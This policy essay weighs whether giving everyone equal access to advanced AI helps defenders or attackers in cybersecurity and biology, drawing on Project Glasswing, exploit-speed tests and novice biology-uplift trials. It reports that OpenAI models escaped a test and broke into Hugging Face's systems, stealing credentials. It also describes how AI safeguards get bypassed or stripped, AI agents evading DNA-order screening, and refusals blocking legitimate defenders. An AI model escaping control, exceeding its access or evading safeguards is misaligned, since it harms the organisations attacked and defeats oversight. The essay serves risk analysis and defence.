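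Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could start fixing flaws before other companies released equally capable models. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools for finding flaws did, but they warn that attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release the models carelessly. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely.

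By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. But the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic pointed out that it was still early, but the backlog remained large. Five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed either 202 or 421, depending on which of Anthropic's own records is used, and even the higher figure is less than 2% of the total. Some of the rest may not matter much. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers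 had rated, Claude considered 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. If he is right, keeping Mythos Preview private gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic suggests, because attackers could already search for flaws with equally good models. Anthropic has stronger evidence for its claim about writing exploits, though it ran most of those tests itself.

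The project also offers a little evidence that copies of an AI find the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues assigned each copy to a different file, partly so that they wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. Garrity lists 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. If attackers' AIs overlap this way with defenders', defenders will already know about many of the flaws that attackers find, though that helps only if they have also repaired them.

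### Hours to attack, weeks to repair

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, which puts everyone who hasn't installed the fix at greater risk. In the past, attackers usually needed weeks to exploit the flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used.

Xiao and colleagues measured how far AI can shorten that delay. They gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it produced working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Mozilla had released such patches a median of 19 days after they appeared in its public code. From 21 Windows patches, the model produced eight exploits for about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices.

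These were laboratory tests. Real attackers also have to find targets and avoid detection, and the Firefox test used only one component of the browser. Opus 4.8, the best model publicly available at the time, produced two Firefox exploits and none for Windows, even with its safeguards off. But a policy of giving everyone the best model would have made Mythos Preview public.

Records of real attacks show a slower change. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of these by the day the flaw was published, up from 23.6% a year earlier. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that attackers used 146 of the serious flaws disclosed in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

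Meanwhile, the average time to repair a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches cited in CIS's *Security Stagflation*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in the study's 19-year history. The study covers incidents up to October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and its researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

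In 2026, the number of known flaws grew much faster than the number under attack. In the second quarter, Rapid7 counted 8,539 newly disclosed serious flaws, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number that attackers newly exploited stayed at about 40. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 flaws that attackers were first seen using in the first half of the year, about 12% more than in the average half-year of 2025. It cites evidence of attacks on only 14 of the 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools.

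This is the best evidence so far for the optimists, since attacks have not yet surged even though many more flaws have been discovered. But it only weakly supports symmetric defence. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public for much of this period, so attackers and defenders didn't have the same AI. The 1,061 disclosed flaws also exclude any that attackers found with AI and kept secret, and the count doesn't measure how many victims each flaw led to.

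### The cost of repairing quickly

Defenders can respond by installing patches sooner, but a hasty patch can break the system. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government saw no sign of an attack. They explain that companies are rushing to patch the flaws AI uncovers, and that this rush can cause glitches.

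Microsoft repaired more than 1,200 flaws in one month, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Experts in the article warn that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. A hospital that tests each patch for a week will avoid some of these failures, but it also gives attackers another week to exploit the flaw. If everyone's AI finds more flaws, the hospital will have to choose between testing and patching quickly more often.

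### Attacks that AI has led

The attackers in the best-documented case of people using an AI to attack real targets apparently worked for a state. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to have Chinese state backing had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work and people had made a few important decisions. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts once it noticed what they were doing.

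Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks hackers, concludes that most of the AI-enabled attacks it saw in the first half of 2026 improved on familiar methods and were not fully autonomous. AI can still help attackers target more people with these methods, but defenders know what to look for.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. Zuckerberg cites the company's response as an example of defenders using open models to patch vulnerabilities.

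Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to detect an intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an attacker from an investigator submitting the attacker's commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company. The company credits the model with investigating the attack, but not with patching the flaws.

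This is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders during an incident. It is weaker evidence that developers should publish their best weights, because the developer of a hosted model can instead lift some restrictions for defenders it has checked. OpenAI (2026) gave Hugging Face this kind of access after the incident, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But checking takes time, and a small company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night can't wait until Monday for approval. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model ready on their own machines. They could also apply for trusted access in advance, though they would depend on the developer to grant it.

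The incident doesn't test symmetric defence, because nobody had misused a public model and the two sides didn't have equal AI. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test, and one was more capable than any model OpenAI had released. A company was able to investigate and contain them with a free model, which is encouraging, but by then they had already stolen credentials and reached several internal systems.

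Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded to the breach by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Open weights provide that access to every attacker as well as every defender. We can't tell from one incident which side gains more.

### Many eyes on code, few hands for repairs

Zuckerberg shares Andreessen's view that open software is safer because many people inspect it, and adds that users of open code can easily upgrade to the latest secure version. Researchers haven't settled whether openness makes even ordinary software safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the evidence on publishing source code inconclusive.

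The Mythos Preview results offer evidence for both sides. OpenBSD's code was public, yet the flaw that Mythos Preview found in it had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers test constantly. On the other hand, Andreessen was right to distrust secrecy, which offers little protection if an AI can write Windows exploits without the source code.

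Defenders don't need access to a model's weights to find flaws in their software, though that access is useful for other reasons. A bank's engineer can find a flaw by reading the software's source code, but reading a model's weights reveals nothing about that software. The engineer has to run the model, and can use a hosted one. Glasswing's partners found their flaws with a model whose weights Anthropic never published.

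Open weights give defenders privacy, control and freedom from refusals. David Sacks said in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that the open-weight model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. This is a real advantage, but attackers who download the weights get the same freedom. Publishing source code favours defenders if it leads to repairs that close the flaws for everybody, whereas publishing weights doesn't close any flaws until somebody uses the model to repair something.

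At the moment, there are too few people to fix the flaws. CIS reports that the backlog has forced some programmes to stop accepting bug reports from outsiders, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. Companies with their own engineers cope better. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that they were mostly fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary access to AI helps defenders, but it comes from defenders who already had staff and money.

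### Code that a computer can prove secure

Zuckerberg may be thinking of formal verification when he predicts that most of the world's code will be verifiably secure. Programmers write down exactly what a program must and must never do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code obeys, and a computer checks the proof. The proof covers every possible input, not only those somebody tests. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the defender would have covered every weak point that the proof deals with.

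Programmers have done this for some small, important programs. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, whereas the core of Linux has tens of millions of lines. Firefox has included some verified encryption code since 2017, but Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find hundreds of flaws elsewhere in the browser.

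AI should make such proofs much easier to produce, because a model can keep trying until the computer accepts one. People will still have to decide what to prove. If they forget to require that only a patient's doctor can open a medical record, a correct proof won't protect the record. Proofs also don't stop criminals from tricking an employee into giving them a password.

An easier step is to use programming languages such as Rust that rule out many common mistakes in how programs use memory. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical software to these languages because it reduces the number of flaws instead of just speeding up repairs. Memory flaws are still possible, because code that controls hardware has to switch off some of the protections, and Mythos Preview found one such flaw in a program written in one of these languages.

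Most of the world's code is therefore far from verifiably secure, and some of it runs on machines whose owners may never replace it. Zuckerberg's prediction could come true eventually, but it isn't a reason to think equal access is safe today.

### When equal access would be enough

Defenders' big advantage is that they can search a program for flaws before anyone else has it. If developers use the best available AI to find and fix flaws in new software before releasing it, attackers with the same AI will find far fewer. This works best if developers do it for all new code and rewriting old code doesn't add flaws faster than they remove them.

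For software already in use, owners would need to install repairs within hours, and the repairs would have to be reliable enough that owners don't turn off automatic updates. Where that is impossible, as with many medical devices, owners need protection that doesn't depend on the repair, such as disconnecting the device from the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, or using AI to detect intruders early. In the example of the million systems, such measures would have to keep attackers out of 19,000 of the 20,000 exposed systems.

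Defenders must also be able to afford the AI and use it without having their requests refused, and somebody has to pay for the repairs that volunteers can't keep up with. A large cloud company may already meet most of these conditions, but a small hospital or a town's water company usually doesn't, and a free model won't provide the engineers it lacks.

Until more defenders are in the first position, a sudden jump in what AI can do will probably help attackers for a while if everyone gets the new model on the same day. A head start for defenders, through a programme like Glasswing or the early copies that Zuckerberg wants to give the government, can shorten that period. But it has to last long enough for people to install the patches, and meanwhile the public goes without the best model.

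## Biology: the risk for which the authors make most exceptions

In cybersecurity, equal access may eventually favour defenders, because a fix works on every computer running the same program, whereas a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a cybersecurity superintelligence, but for biology he proposes controls on physical materials. Amodei sees some hope for defence against hackers but expects little from defence against biological attacks. Andreessen makes no such exception and lists biological defence alongside cyberdefence as work for AI.

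### Why the same AI helps attackers more

An attacker has to succeed only once, and an infectious agent then spreads without further help. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, design a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and deliver it to whole populations, including people who don't want it. AI can greatly speed up the design, but trials still need volunteers and nurses still have to give injections.

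Suppose a vaccine takes five weeks to design and 45 weeks to test, make and deliver. An AI that designs vaccines ten times as fast cuts the total from 50 weeks to 45.5. The attacker's work also has slow physical steps, but the attacker can spend months on them before anybody knows, whereas the defenders are short of time as soon as the first people fall ill.

Discoveries in biology also favor attackers more than discoveries in software do. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually learns what to repair, but finding a way to make a germ more dangerous doesn't reveal how to cure the disease. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defenders would eventually win where they could cover every weak point in advance, but no country can stockpile vaccines against every germ someone might make. Cleaner indoor air and good masks come closer to that coverage because they work against many germs, including unknown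 ones, and governments can pay for them before an attack.

Andreessen called for AI in biological defence in 2023 without naming an agency or a budget, and Britain now has both. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced that up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments would go towards using AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats. Eleven days earlier, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The lab is the kind of effort Andreessen wanted, but it is far too new to show whether defence can keep up with the threat.

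In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg writes that the long-term answer is "to accelerate scientific progress, not slow it down". He also asks regulators to approve treatments faster, which is sensible because testing is one of the stages that a cleverer AI shortens least. If faster trials and approval saved 15 weeks in the example above, the total would fall to about 30 weeks, a much bigger gain than from faster design. But 30 weeks is still more than half a year, and giving everyone the same AI would do little to shorten it further.

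### What the trials have found

The first experiments found little sign that AI helps attackers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant improvement over the internet alone. It also describes a RAND exercise in which teams with a language model produced attack plans that were no more viable than those of teams without one.

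By May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4, the measured uplift was larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier studies, lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic made its decision on safeguards partly on the basis of trials measuring how much its models helped novices towards acquiring a bioweapon. They also point out that earlier uplift studies had perhaps eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one unusually able person can change the result a lot.

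Amodei may have had these trials in mind when he wrote that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. Anthropic's evidence from real laboratory work was weaker. The same comparison of studies lists a controlled laboratory test by the company, with eight people, that found no evidence of uplift. It also lists a ten-person randomised trial from 2025 in which the group with AI did somewhat better, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

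Larger studies followed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had non-experts write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares those who used AI with those who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory.

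| Study | What participants did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Wrote a protocol | 4.7 times the odds that it was feasible | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% | 0.24 to 2.62 times |
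| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | Completed a typical laboratory task | 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first two results are impressive but easy to misread. When the odds of success rise 4.7 times, the chance of success rises by less. If 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are one to four, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a chance of about 54%, or 2.7 times as high. For the second result, the blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the novices' accuracy as roughly 5% without AI and 17% with it, so they were wrong most of the time even with AI. Novices with AI still beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of questions where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

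In the most realistic test, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants got equipment, a safety course and a list of goals, but no instructions. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

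That result surprised most of the experts. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. But the trial had only nine successes in all, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. If AI had doubled the odds of success, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. Their pooled estimate across all the tasks is more informative. It suggests a modest benefit, with a range that runs from some hindrance to an uplift slightly above the 2.53 recorded for Opus 4.

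The AI group also got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In one basic task, growing cells, the AI group had a success rate of 69%, compared with 55% for the others, and finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

AISI is more positive about AI's help in the laboratory. It reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. But it doesn't give a success rate for people without AI, and participants may have kept asking questions because their experiments were going well. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success in the one task where they had enough successes to test for one.

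### Why a good plan may fail in the laboratory

Most test questions come from experts, who know what to ask and which technical terms to use. A novice may leave out a fact the model needs and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Novices also have to handle equipment and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, adds that tests built from charts in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

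AI can help with nearly every step of a project and still not change the outcome. If a project has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each, the chance of finishing is about 11%. Raising the chance for every step to 90% roughly triples the chance of finishing, to about 35%. But if one step has only a 5% chance of success and AI doesn't help with it, the chance of finishing can't exceed 5%, however much AI helps with the other nine.

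It therefore matters which step holds novices back, and whether better models will remove that obstacle. Many people thought the trial showed that the obstacle was hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But only 29 had used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

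That raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to as much as 41%. The 29 may have been the most able participants, so the others might have done worse even with correct advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial with current models could well show more uplift.

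Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on people's lack of lab experience for security, since they think the simplest route to harm needs only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial is evidence against that conclusion for novices using the models of 2025, since more than 90% of them failed at simplified tasks in a laboratory equipped for them. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and already know how to do the practical work.

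### What the rarity of past attacks shows

Zuckerberg points out that biological attacks have been possible for decades yet rare, perhaps because they pay less than hacking. He is partly right. Thousands of trained people could have attempted one and almost none did, which is good evidence that few experts want to. Money probably explains some of the difference, since a ransomware gang wouldn't profit from an epidemic, but that reasoning doesn't apply to people who kill for other reasons. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks.

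A history without attacks also rules out less than one might expect. Suppose nobody has deliberately started an epidemic in 50 years. If such attacks happened at random at an average rate of 6% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. By the usual statistical standard, 50 years without an attack therefore rule out only rates above about 6% a year. If AI then made ten times as many people capable of an attack, and the new people were just as unlikely to want to carry one out, the same history would be compatible with an average of up to six attacks every ten years. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't establish that from the historical record.

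The larger problem is that the record of attacks comes from a time when few people had the skill to carry one out. Amodei's argument about motive and ability is relevant here, because many people who wanted to attack but couldn't would have left no trace in that record. We therefore can't infer how many of them there were from how rare attacks have been.

Skill isn't the only obstacle, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a scenario in which a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense for the risk to rise less than novices' success if many people would still lack the motive or materials, and if some outbreaks come from accidents. These forecasts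 are informed guesses, but they suggest that while the rarity of past attacks is a reason to expect fewer attacks than the number of capable people would imply, it does little to show that attacks won't increase.

### Checking orders for DNA

Zuckerberg is probably right that physical materials are easier to control than knowledge, because anyone can copy a file for free, but a company has to make and ship DNA. Before filling an order, the company can compare it with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

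The companies screened orders poorly when researchers tested them. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing genetic material from a virus that had once caused a pandemic. That material is still far from being a weapon, and the buyer would need laboratory skills that most novices in the trial lacked. But the suppliers failed at the step where Zuckerberg hopes to stop an attacker. When Amodei wrote about the study in January 2026, US federal law did not require suppliers to screen orders.

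Voluntary screening would be weak even if nearly every supplier took part, because an attacker refused by 37 suppliers can send the order to the 38th. The rule therefore has to bind every supplier, including those abroad. Even then, screeners will have to improve as AI does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert in a test of evading such screening.

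These are reasons to make screening mandatory and to keep testing it, and Zuckerberg and Amodei could probably agree on both. They disagree about how far screening can replace safeguards on AI. Zuckerberg wants companies to keep reducing the biological risks in their models, but he puts physical controls first among his proposals for government. Amodei doesn't think screening can replace safeguards on AI, and the MIT result supports him because, with suppliers that careless, a model's refusal might have been the only obstacle to an attacker.

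Laboratories that run experiments for customers may need similar checks. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still prepared the supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and Turner notes that AutoDNA's developers haven't shown that it would let novices do dangerous work. But the person making the request needs less practical skill, so automation could weaken the obstacle that seems to have protected us so far, although the laboratory's owner can at least see what the customer wants to do.

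### Whether safeguards last once people can download a model

Safeguards on hosted models have improved most in biology. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get around one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. They had also succeeded with every other system they had tested. Ordinary users also had little trouble with the safeguards of mid-2025, since about 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

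Safeguards are much less durable in open-weight models. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, and that it has seen only limited progress on preventing this, even in experimental academic work.

Hosted safeguards can therefore delay misuse until an open model catches up. In late 2025, AISI estimated that closed models generally led open ones by four to eight months. That could be long enough to repair a good deal of software, as Project Glasswing tried to do, but it is probably too short to develop and test protection against an engineered germ and deliver it to a whole population. A delay of months helps much less in biology unless governments use it for something quick, such as a rule on DNA orders.

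Strict safeguards can also block legitimate research. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gave an ordinary research question to two Claude models and four leading open-weight ones. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five answered. A molecular biologist gave the best answers, from two open models, 85% and Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. The result shows why a legitimate scientist might prefer the open models, though one harmless question can't show how they would respond to a dangerous one.

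Developers also can't count on good evidence arriving before a release. Companies launched four new frontier models during the eight-week trial, notes one of its researchers in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researcher proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and strengthening safeguards if they find a problem. This works only if the developer can reverse the release, which it can't do after publishing the weights. Zuckerberg's promise to adjust if harmful examples appear has the same limit.

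Quick tests before release are possible but less informative. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a dangerous project with either the company's new model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. This is the right comparison for judging marginal risk. But the participants only wrote plans, and Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant. The company has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

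Filtering the training data would reduce reliance on refusals. AISI has seen early evidence that filtering can keep harmful abilities out of a model while preserving useful ones, but considers it unclear how precise and effective the method can be in practice. Precision matters because much of the knowledge that could help someone make a disease also helps scientists fight it. If filtering works well enough, a developer could publish a model without the most dangerous knowledge and host a fuller version for scientists it has checked.

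Withholding the fuller version might not protect it for long. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AISI, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology programs from limited published information. AISI expects agents to get better at this. Developers who wanted to prevent misuse of such a tool would then have to be careful about what they published in the accompanying paper, as well as who could download the model.
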